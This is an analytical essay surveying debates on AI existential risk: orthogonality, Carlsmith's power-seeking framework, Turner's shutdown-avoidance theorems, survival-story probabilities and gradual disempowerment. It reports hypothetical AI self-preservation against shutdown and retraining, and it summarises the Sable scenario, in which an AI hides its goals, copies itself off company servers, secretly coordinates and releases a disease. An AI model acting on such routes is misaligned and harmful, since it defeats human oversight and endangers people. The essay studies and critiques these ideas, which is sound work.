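Premise 1: People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.

Premise 2: An agent can combine any degree of intelligence with any goals whatever.

Conclusion: Humanity therefore faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if "intelligence" is read charitably in each, but that the word then has two meanings and the conclusion doesn't follow. On their reading, the claim about control uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence. This is the sense in which Bostrom describes superintelligence, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The claim about goals uses the word differently. When Bostrom defends the orthogonality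 thesis, he says that "intelligence" roughly means the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding good means to a given end.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, it seems false that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could eventually wonder what the point was. A mind that is better than ours at practically everything should be better at this too.

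The argument might instead use "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence throughout. The program AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human, but it isn't dangerous because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to notice that its opponent would take a bribe, or that someone could cut off its electricity. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to step outside a task as a mark of general intelligence, and they ask why a machine that had it wouldn't also question the task itself. They imagine an improved Go program, "AlphaGo+++", which can think that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go. This limit on its thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

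Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it might sometimes do so, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer would nearly always be its present one. A threat could be an exception. Suppose a stronger AI promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser changed its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it found if the maximiser refused. The maximiser would agree because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

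He also thinks "can't think" is ambiguous. A superintelligent Go program could consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility", but it would reject it, because for this program "utility" means winning at Go. If someone rephrased the sentence in terms of human suffering, the program could agree and carry on, since it doesn't care about suffering. Müller and Cannon do discuss the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation, but they treat it as an extra assumption that needs its own defence.

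Häggström admits that his reply would fail if what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" were true. This requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any agent that discovers them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström is sceptical that all three are true. Even if they were, humanity might not survive. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality aims only at the greatest total pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would have a moral reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that humanity keep the Milky Way and give up the rest of the universe.

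Häggström has the stronger argument in the dispute over meaning. One notion of intelligence, skill at achieving goals in a wide range of circumstances, seems to fit both premises. A machine with enough of it might escape control, and it could understand moral arguments as a confidence trickster understands honesty, well enough to use them. But when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. That makes the stability of its goal true more or less by definition, and he concedes that the answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. A definition can't show that engineers will build such a machine rather than one whose aims are as mixed and changeable as a person's.

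The two premises also don't establish how large the risk is. Häggström thinks the conclusion still holds because the tall order isn't certain to be true, which leaves some risk above zero, but that is a low standard. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent, but this is a personal judgement that rests on much more than orthogonality.

The argument also has a social function. Häggström calls it a kind of cornerstone of the motivation for research on AI alignment, the attempt to give advanced AI goals that agree with human flourishing. Since he defends the argument, his description is fair evidence that it has helped to justify the field. People who work in the field have a stake in its survival, but that doesn't count against the argument's reasoning.

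### Pinker and the alpha male

According to the psychologist Steven Pinker, stories of AI catastrophe project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to an end, he wrote on the website Edge, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributes human despots' desire to dominate to the way natural selection shaped the human brain. He finds it telling that so few prophets of technology imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule.

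This objection works well against R.U.R., where Radius demands to be master over people, and against many of the films that followed, but it works less well against Bostrom. Pinker's remark that goals are separate from intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis. As MIRI replies, two machines with unrelated final goals may still choose similar means. The paperclip machine takes control of things because control is useful for making paperclips, not because it has a taste for ruling.

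MIRI's supporting evidence is weaker than its logic. MIRI argues that nature is "red in tooth and claw" because it is inhuman, not because it is male, and that cooperation between species lasts only where it helps the partners reproduce. But living things compete because natural selection favoured ancestors that competed, whereas engineers select AI systems for other qualities, such as usefulness to customers. Pinker could therefore extend his complaint to the rest of the animal kingdom and say that MIRI has projected a product of evolution onto machines. MIRI itself warns against expecting AI to resemble animals closely. Without the evidence from animals, the case for a power-hungry machine rests entirely on the claim that power is useful.

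### From having a goal to seeking power

Many things have goals but don't try to take over the world. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out what else a machine would need for takeover to be a rational choice.

Some of his conditions concern the system's abilities as an agent. It must be able to make and compare plans, and a plan must be driving its behaviour at the time. A language model, which produces text, might be able to write an excellent plan without choosing its words to carry one out. The system must also stick to its plans, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Finally, takeover must be among the options it considers. People with ordinary goals, such as fetching coffee, don't usually consider whether ruling the world would make success more certain.

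The machine must also care about causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period. In Carlsmith's coffee example, if a machine has to bring the coffee within five minutes, taking over the world doesn't help if it would take longer than that. He thinks this is a weak point in the older arguments, which often assume a machine that cares about the entire future. Training an AI to make money over the next year gives it a reason to care about that year, but it isn't obvious why it should care about everything after that.

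The remaining conditions concern incentives. Carlsmith lists five factors: how good the best peaceful option is, how good a successful takeover would be, how much the machine dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. His framework treats the choice roughly as a calculation of expected value, which can be written as an inequality. Let *B* be the value of the best peaceful option, *S* the value of success, *I* the cost of the steps the machine dislikes, *F* the value of failure and *p* the probability of success. The machine attempts a takeover only if

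*p*(*S* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

Suppose the machine has no scruples and values peace at 90, success at 100 and failure at 0. It will then try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If failure is worth −100, perhaps because people would replace the machine with one that had the opposite goal, the chance must be above 95 per cent. If the steps along the way reduce the value of success by 15, to 85, the machine never tries, because even certain success is worth less to it than peace.

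Bostrom avoids these calculations by making takeover almost effortless in his story. In one variant, a machine has the task of making at least one paperclip, and it takes over the world to check repeatedly that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it makes sense only if conquering the world is less trouble for the machine than living with a tiny doubt. When success is nearly certain, the machine can ignore the risk of failure, and the slightest advantage is enough reason to take over. Its scruples also matter less if it has so many routes to power that it can find one it doesn't object to. If takeover is harder, the outcome depends on details of the machine's motives that the older arguments rarely cover. An agent that cares about making one paperclip and also about spending the week with its family might well stay at home and put up with the doubt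 if conquering the world would take a month.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether useful machines would consistently maximise anything. A utility maximiser gives every outcome a value and always does whatever it expects to produce the most value. Harmless goals can become deadly in such an agent. One person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they will fight if there isn't enough energy for both projects. No real agent is a perfect maximiser, because that would take more computation than any physical system can perform. Grace calls agents that push towards a goal without being maximisers "pseudo-agents", and she counts humans among them.

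She places a thermostat near one end of a spectrum and, near the other, a system that goes so far to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit that it pays for research and builds a mining empire. There may be many useful machines in between that never search for strange new routes to their goals. A household robot could run on a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, go north". It might tidy the house reliably without any tendency to improve itself or acquire the neighbour's house. Customers might prefer such machines, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

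Some writers expect imperfect agents to make themselves more consistent over time, because inconsistency leaves them worse off. Grace shows that this can fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with its ranking of oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

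Her objection shows that a machine can be useful without being a paperclip maximiser, but not that developers will stop at that kind of machine, and the economics have shifted since 2022. Grace described a possible future in which most customers wanted systems that turn an input into an output, like the image generator DALL-E. By 2025 Tarsney was describing "language agents", which take an objective from a user, plan how to achieve it and carry out the plan. These may still be pseudo-agents. How they behave when their task becomes difficult is an empirical question, and the incidents of 2026 are relevant to it.

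### Can anyone prove that machines would seek power?

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with mathematics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains why this is harder than it looks. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The takeover argument also depends on the claim that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks nobody has established it.

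The most influential theorems come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it always chose the best action, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the agent's current state. E is the average over the different reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well under many possible goals.

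In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Each room leads to further states, but an agent that shuts down stays shut down. Turner and colleagues shuffle a set of rewards among the states in every possible way. They prove that, in most shuffles, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, and that moving towards more options is usually the best choice. For example, if a patient agent could spend its future in any one of four states, including shutdown, and each had a different reward, shutdown would have the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles. They infer that such agents would tend to resist being turned off, and they conjecture that the agents would also accumulate resources to other agents' detriment.

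Thorstad's first objection is that a machine could avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance helps explain why people couldn't stop a machine that already planned to disempower them, but not why it would have that plan. His second objection is that engineers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers a great many options, so by the same theorem most agents would go there. If that is right, engineers can easily remove the danger. But if a sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

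Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffle would swap these numbers, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Neither upbringing nor AI training is a random shuffle. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with the similar point that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. Carlsmith says the alignment worry is that developers can't yet select a machine's motives as reliably as carmakers arrange parts, and he regards this as an open empirical question.

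Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that question. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, which refused on moral grounds. The refusal is some evidence that current models understand what people mean by an instruction, but it is poor evidence about what an AI would do with real power. A model with bad goals would also have good reason to refuse, and Thorstad acknowledges that such a system would be unlikely to announce its plans.

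The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also doubts that power is a convergent goal. He finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity could close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney, responding to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad, thinks the original idea contains some truth. He considers an agent that faces a branching series of choices and chance events, and gives it goals at random, favouring no outcome and excluding no set of preferences in advance. He counts something as a convergent goal if such an agent would be more likely than not to pursue it, and concludes that power qualifies. But one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants, and in those cases the result can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

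If one key opens rooms 1 and 2, and another opens rooms 3 and 4, the better key depends on what someone wants from the rooms. But a master key that opens all four is at least as good as either, whatever they want. For the same reason, Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This agrees with Carlsmith's view that the older arguments depend on takeover being easy. Tarsney also assumes that the agent always maximises expected utility, so his proof doesn't cover Grace's pseudo-agents.

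*The Veto Variable* tries to defend instrumental convergence without assumptions about how likely different goals are. It aims to avoid Gallow's criticism by treating the human ability to override a machine as a disadvantage to that machine whatever its goal. The paper concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of a pressure but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". A paperclip maximiser would have a reason to remove the human veto, but whether it acted on that reason would depend on how much it would lose by trying, and therefore on its means of defeating the people who held the veto.

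## The Sable story and the means to defeat humanity

Bostrom says little about how the paperclip machine beats the people who try to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, tell a fuller story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Their story follows an AI called Sable from its training to the extinction of humanity. They want to show that there is at least one way for a superintelligence to win. They don't offer the story as a forecast, because they expect a real superintelligence to win in some way that nobody has thought of.

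### From a maths problem to extinction

A company called Galvanic trains Sable, which has a lasting memory, reasons in a form that people can't read, and gets better the more chips it can use at once. Galvanic sets it to work overnight on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, using 200,000 chips. Training has given Sable preferences that nobody at the company intended or knows about, and during the night it works out that it will satisfy those preferences better if Galvanic can't retrain it. This stage of the story requires Sable to be able to plan and to have an aim that conflicts with human control. The book's earlier chapters argue that training tends to produce unintended aims like these. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because sugar fed their ancestors, but people also enjoy sweeteners with no calories.

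Galvanic then sells Sable's services, so many copies run at the same time. They want the same things and cooperate in secret, and soon one copy is running on computers that Galvanic doesn't control. The story easily meets the coordination requirement because the copies have a common origin, like Čapek's robots, which all came from one factory. To act in the world, Sable acquires money and uses it to hire people, few of whom know they are working for a machine.

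Next, Sable releases an engineered disease. The survivors need treatments that only AI can develop quickly enough, so they give AI systems more chips, and robots take over the jobs of the dead. Unlike the robots in R.U.R., which killed the people they needed, Sable spends most of this stage keeping the human economy running until machines can maintain themselves. It then makes itself far more intelligent, which it had put off until then because it couldn't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals. It uses the Earth's resources for its own projects, and the remaining humans die.

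The plot contains no contradiction. Sable is also more believable as a single mind than a machine that cares only about paperclips, because its aims are a jumble of by-products. The doubts are practical, since the plot works only if the escaped copy stays hidden, the hired helpers keep working, the disease behaves as planned the first time, and no rival AI interferes.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

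Yudkowsky and Soares think that criticizing these details misses the point. Someone who plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. Foreseeing those moves would require playing as well as the program. Similarly, the book notes that anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. If a superintelligence is to humanity as Stockfish is to a beginner, then blocking Sable's plan would only show that people could survive one line of attack devised by two humans.

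That is a good answer to critics who think that by refuting the Sable story they have refuted AI takeover. But people are confident that Stockfish will win because chess programs have repeatedly beaten humans. There is no such record of AI against humanity, so the comparison depends on the two contests being alike, and they differ in several ways.

Chess players start with equal armies, but skill can make up for a good deal of missing material. A version of the program Leela trained to play without its queen can beat strong players in fast games. However, a program left with only its king and pawns against a full army would lose to a decent club player. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly argues that whether an AI system's bid for power succeeds depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's ability, and that "better than human" is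 a long way from "arbitrarily capable". The opposition may also have AI systems of its own.

Chess players can see the whole board, whereas Sable would have to guess what governments and security teams know. Programs can beat people even when information is hidden, as Libratus did against four professional poker players in 2017. But it took 120,000 hands to show that Libratus was better, because the better poker player often loses a single hand. A machine that must hide would get few second chances, but it could choose when to act. Carlsmith thinks a system with long-term aims might behave well for years until the risk of being caught was worth taking.

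A chess program can also practise against itself millions of times before it meets an opponent. Biology and engineering are slower, because cells take time to grow and new machines fail in ways that no simulation predicted. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. A defender of the Sable story can reply that people caused much of that delay, and that a better thinker learns more from each experiment. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes that once took laboratories months or years to work out. But it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had determined over about fifty years. No such collection exists for a weapon or material that nobody has ever made.

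The largest difference between Sable and Stockfish is that Sable depends on its opponents, who supply its electricity and new chips for most of the story. Carlsmith points out that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that research and manufacturing need equipment that is hard to hide. But he adds that a system could pay, persuade or threaten people to help, and that it would need them less if more factories and power grids were automated. It might even gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want.

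Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could hardly have guessed that the strangers on the ships had sticks that killed at a distance. But although the few hundred Spaniards who landed with Cortés had guns, they won with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies who had their own quarrel with the Aztecs. This history suggests that a weaker force can win by exploiting its opponents' divisions. What Sable does is more like this than like a chess game.

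The chess comparison correctly implies that a machine with a big enough advantage would beat people in ways they couldn't foresee. But it doesn't show how big the advantage would have to be, given everything people would start with, or that a machine would reach it before anyone noticed the danger.

### What reviewers disputed

Newspaper reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. David Shariatmadari in the Guardian found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche in the New York Times compared it to a Scientology manual, which criticizes its manner more than its argument. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker's *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying* argued that such warnings help the companies they condemn, which could be true even if Sable's plan would work.

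People who take the risk seriously made deeper criticisms. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the argument depends on AI becoming dangerous in a sudden leap, an assumption the book hardly defends. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, agreed with much of the book but had a similar doubt about the story, in which the leap comes from a fictional technique that lets Sable think much better with more chips. The philosopher William MacAskill added that developers can test and retrain their systems, which evolution could not do with humans. If progress is gradual, developers will have many weaker systems to learn from, and some of those will fail in public.

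Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the danger doesn't depend on a sudden leap. The book also has a reply to the hope of learning from weaker systems. Engineers can only practise on machines that couldn't take over if they tried, and must eventually trust one that could. A method that worked on every earlier machine may fail on that one, and there is no second attempt. Gradual progress doesn't remove this difficulty. But if the last safe machine is nearly the same as the first dangerous one, evidence from one is good evidence about the other. Sable is frightening partly because the story makes the two machines very different.

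Yudkowsky and Soares are open about wanting the book, including its story, to persuade readers to support an international treaty that would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Reviews, good or bad, are weak evidence of whether the story has persuaded them.

### What 81 papers leave out

Most of this argument took place in magazines and on blogs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observed that hardly any scholarly work sets out the sceptical position rigorously, with Müller and Cannon as one exception. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, found that the scholarship also neglects the physical and social world in which a takeover would have to happen.

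Three researchers searched two large databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 for articles that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". The search returned 233 results. They removed 45 duplicates, dropped 78 more after reading the abstracts, and excluded another 29 that didn't meet their criteria when read in full. At least two of them read each of the remaining 81 papers. They examined how the papers defined AI and risk, how they treated time and probability, and what background conditions they discussed.

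The most striking finding Bareis and colleagues report is that almost none of the papers dealt with the conditions AI depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. The typical paper treated AI as an isolated agent whose abilities keep growing, and few considered what people and institutions might do about it. The exceptions included Thorstad, who had written about the physical limits on shrinking transistors, and Leggett, who compared runaway AI to the corporate economy, a machine already out of control whose only goal is a return on capital. Bareis and colleagues conclude that AI takeover is closer to a "wishful worry", a problem it would be nice to have instead of the actual ones, than to a future that policymakers should prioritise.

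The finding fits the weaknesses of the chess comparison, which also leaves out the power station, but it supports a weaker conclusion than that. The review reports "almost no contribution" without giving a count, so we can't tell how many papers came close. It covers only journal articles in English, and Bareis and colleagues admit that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. Some careful advocates also publish elsewhere. Carlsmith's report, which discusses chips, money, secrecy and human labour, was not a journal article. The search was also a year too early to include the Sable story, which does have a company under commercial pressure and a machine short of chips, although nobody in it organises much resistance because nobody knows there is an enemy.

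A gap in a literature also doesn't show that its subject is implausible. A paper about whether an AI would resist being switched off doesn't need to discuss the supply of chips. Bareis and colleagues suspect "strategic ignorance", meaning that authors leave out whatever would complicate their predictions. But the omissions could also come from ordinary specialisation, since most of these authors were computer scientists and engineers. The review does establish that journal articles alone aren't enough to judge whether a plan like Sable's would work in the real economy.

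### Six probabilities

Bareis and colleagues also distrust putting numbers on catastrophe because they think it makes guesses look precise. Carlsmith's 2021 calculation is a good test of that complaint because he shows all his working. He broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The systems he has in mind can outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as science or hacking. They can also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them.

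| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Final result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
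| 5. This grows until nearly all humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The table shows Carlsmith's estimates from 2021, which give a result of about 5 per cent. He said that the numbers should be held "very lightly", and by May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

Because the calculation is a product, changing one step changes the result in the same proportion. The Sable story is about the fifth step. Carlsmith gave it only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity. Two people could accept all his other estimates and still disagree about this one. Someone who found the chess argument convincing might put it at 90 per cent, which would raise the total to 11.6 per cent. Someone who thought that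 factories and armies would decide the matter might put it at 10 per cent, which would lower the total to 1.3 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps together, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

It is therefore easy in this case to correct the impression that the answer is precise, and people can use the chain to see where they disagree. A more serious worry is that chains like this give answers that are too low.

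Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver wrote that even a 50 per cent chance at each stage gave Trump only about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won, and although one event can't prove a probability wrong, the method has a flaw. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fourth should go up. People find this hard to imagine in advance, so they tend to give later stages the same probabilities they would have given at the start.

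People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If someone splits an event that is bound to happen into ten stages and cautiously gives each a probability of 90 per cent, the product is only 35 per cent. Multiplying the stages also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen without all six of his steps, for instance if someone released a dangerous system by accident, and he suggests adding a percentage point or two. That may be too little, because a second, independent route that was just as likely would nearly double the total, to about 10 per cent.

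To check for these biases, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he already knew the answer he had reached with six steps. He also points out that a short argument can hide how many conditions a takeover requires. Sable's victory does require many. Some biases also push the estimate up. Carlsmith says that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, and that detailed visions of the future like this one usually turn out to be wrong.

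### What would have to go right

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask what would have to be true for humanity to survive. A reply in the same journal, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), says that this reverses the usual reasoning, because it starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. Cappelen and colleagues identify four ways humanity could survive. Science may never produce extremely powerful AI, which they call a technical plateau, or humanity may ban it, which they call a cultural plateau. If such AI does arrive, its goals may keep it from destroying people (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

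They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident research. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Destruction requires all four to fail, so one multiplies the chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each way out has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. They work through five imaginary people:

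| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

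The strong optimist thinks each way out is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, but their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues use the table mainly to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the risk. If there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens, keeping the chance of destruction under 5 per cent requires alignment or oversight to work in more than 90 per cent of the remaining cases.

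Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone is entitled to so much confidence. AI has improved steadily with more computing power, and a technical plateau would protect humanity only if progress stopped before millions of human-level AIs were running the economy and the weapons. A ban would require rivals to give up a race that each hopes to win. Powerful systems may come into conflict with people over resources, or because people plan to control them. When Rory Svarc defended the alignment story, Cappelen and colleagues answered that humanity may be unable to deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself.

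Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight depends on the length of time they consider, which is a few thousand years. Every safeguard is fallible, and small risks add up. A yearly risk of one in a thousand, if it never falls, gives a 63 per cent chance of disaster over a thousand years. AI might lower the risk by helping to make AI safer, but they reply that safety would sometimes lag behind new abilities, and that enough of these periods would eventually be fatal.

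Cappelen and colleagues' method uses the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's, although it looks like the opposite. Each of Carlsmith's steps can fail, with chances of 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 per cent, and each failure is a way for humanity to survive. Sceptics usually ask the pessimist for a detailed story and then find holes in it, as the reviewers did with Sable. Cappelen and colleagues instead ask the optimist for a story, which turns out to have holes too. That is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure nothing will go wrong, but it doesn't justify starting from the assumption of doom, which needs an argument as much as any other starting point.

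The method can also produce estimates that are too high or too low. The estimate is too high if there are ways to survive that aren't on the list. A fifth way with a 50 per cent chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues accept that one could add such an option and mention a world in which hostile AIs keep one another in check, though they count this as a special case of oversight. The estimate is too low if the ways to survive tend to fail together. If the failure of the first cut the chances of the other three from 50 to 25 per cent, the moderate optimist's figure would rise to 21 per cent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, notes that such "linear" models of risk have philosophical limits.

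Their result is also an estimate of destruction, not takeover. "Destroyed" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It leaves out a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives, which would still be a takeover in the sense used here. Their figure also covers the next few thousand years, so it can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's figure for 2070.

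The four stories do make one weakness in Sable's plan easier to see. Sable succeeds because nobody gets a clear warning until it is too late, but Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the likelier routes to a ban. They imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since the city survives, nobody halts the research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that preventing an accident can have a hidden downside and that campaigners should be ready to make use of accidents that occur, but not that people should let them happen. An accident would be more likely to lead to a ban if it was large, if an AI had plainly caused it, and if the company couldn't claim to have fixed the problem with a small adjustment.

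## Gradual disempowerment, or losing control without a conqueror

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems improve in small steps, companies and governments give them more and more of the work, and people end up with hardly any influence over what happens to them. Sable secretly plans its victory, but these systems could leave people just as powerless without needing to plan or conspire, even if each one does exactly what somebody asked.

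### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, cultures and states give people a fair amount of what they want. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and willing to cooperate. If machines could do the work, the systems would no longer need people. People would also be less able to steer them, since workers who aren't needed have little leverage when they strike.

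In today's economy, someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody else wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complicated work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that work as well. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and students would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine might soon have. As wages fell, people would also matter less as customers.

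"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a milder outcome in which people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while more and more of the economy serves purposes that aren't theirs. In its harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that many can't afford necessities, although entertainment may be almost free.

Culture is a less obvious case. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. But if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most stories and opinions, an idea could spread widely while harming everyone who believed it. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so it entered later models' training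 data. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so this is only a hint of how ideas could circulate without them.

### A state that no longer lives on its citizens' work

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. They contrast such states with "rentier states", which live mainly on outside income such as oil money and can be less responsive to their citizens.

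An invented country shows how AI could have the same effect. The amounts are in billions a year.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's work and spending | 80 | 15 |
| Tax from AI companies | 20 | 285 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue lost if half of all human work stops for a year | 40 | 7.5 |
| Extra tax if better schools raise people's output by a fifth | 16 | 3 |

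A long general strike would cost the government 40 per cent of its revenue before AI, but only 2.5 per cent afterwards. Suppose the better schools cost 10 billion a year. Before AI they brought in 6 billion more than they cost, but afterwards they lose 7 billion. The government is three times as rich and could easily pay for them, but it no longer has a financial reason to. Police officers who live among the parents may refuse to break up a protest, but automated police would not. Elections might continue, with ministers relying on AI systems for advice on what to propose, how to write it and what is already law.

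The example shows a change in incentives, but governments don't act only on financial incentives. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, who do little paid work, partly because pensioners vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These are fair objections to the idea that institutions look after people only when they need their labour. But in both cases most of the population still works, and the police and army are still made up of people, so we can't tell from either what would happen if that changed.

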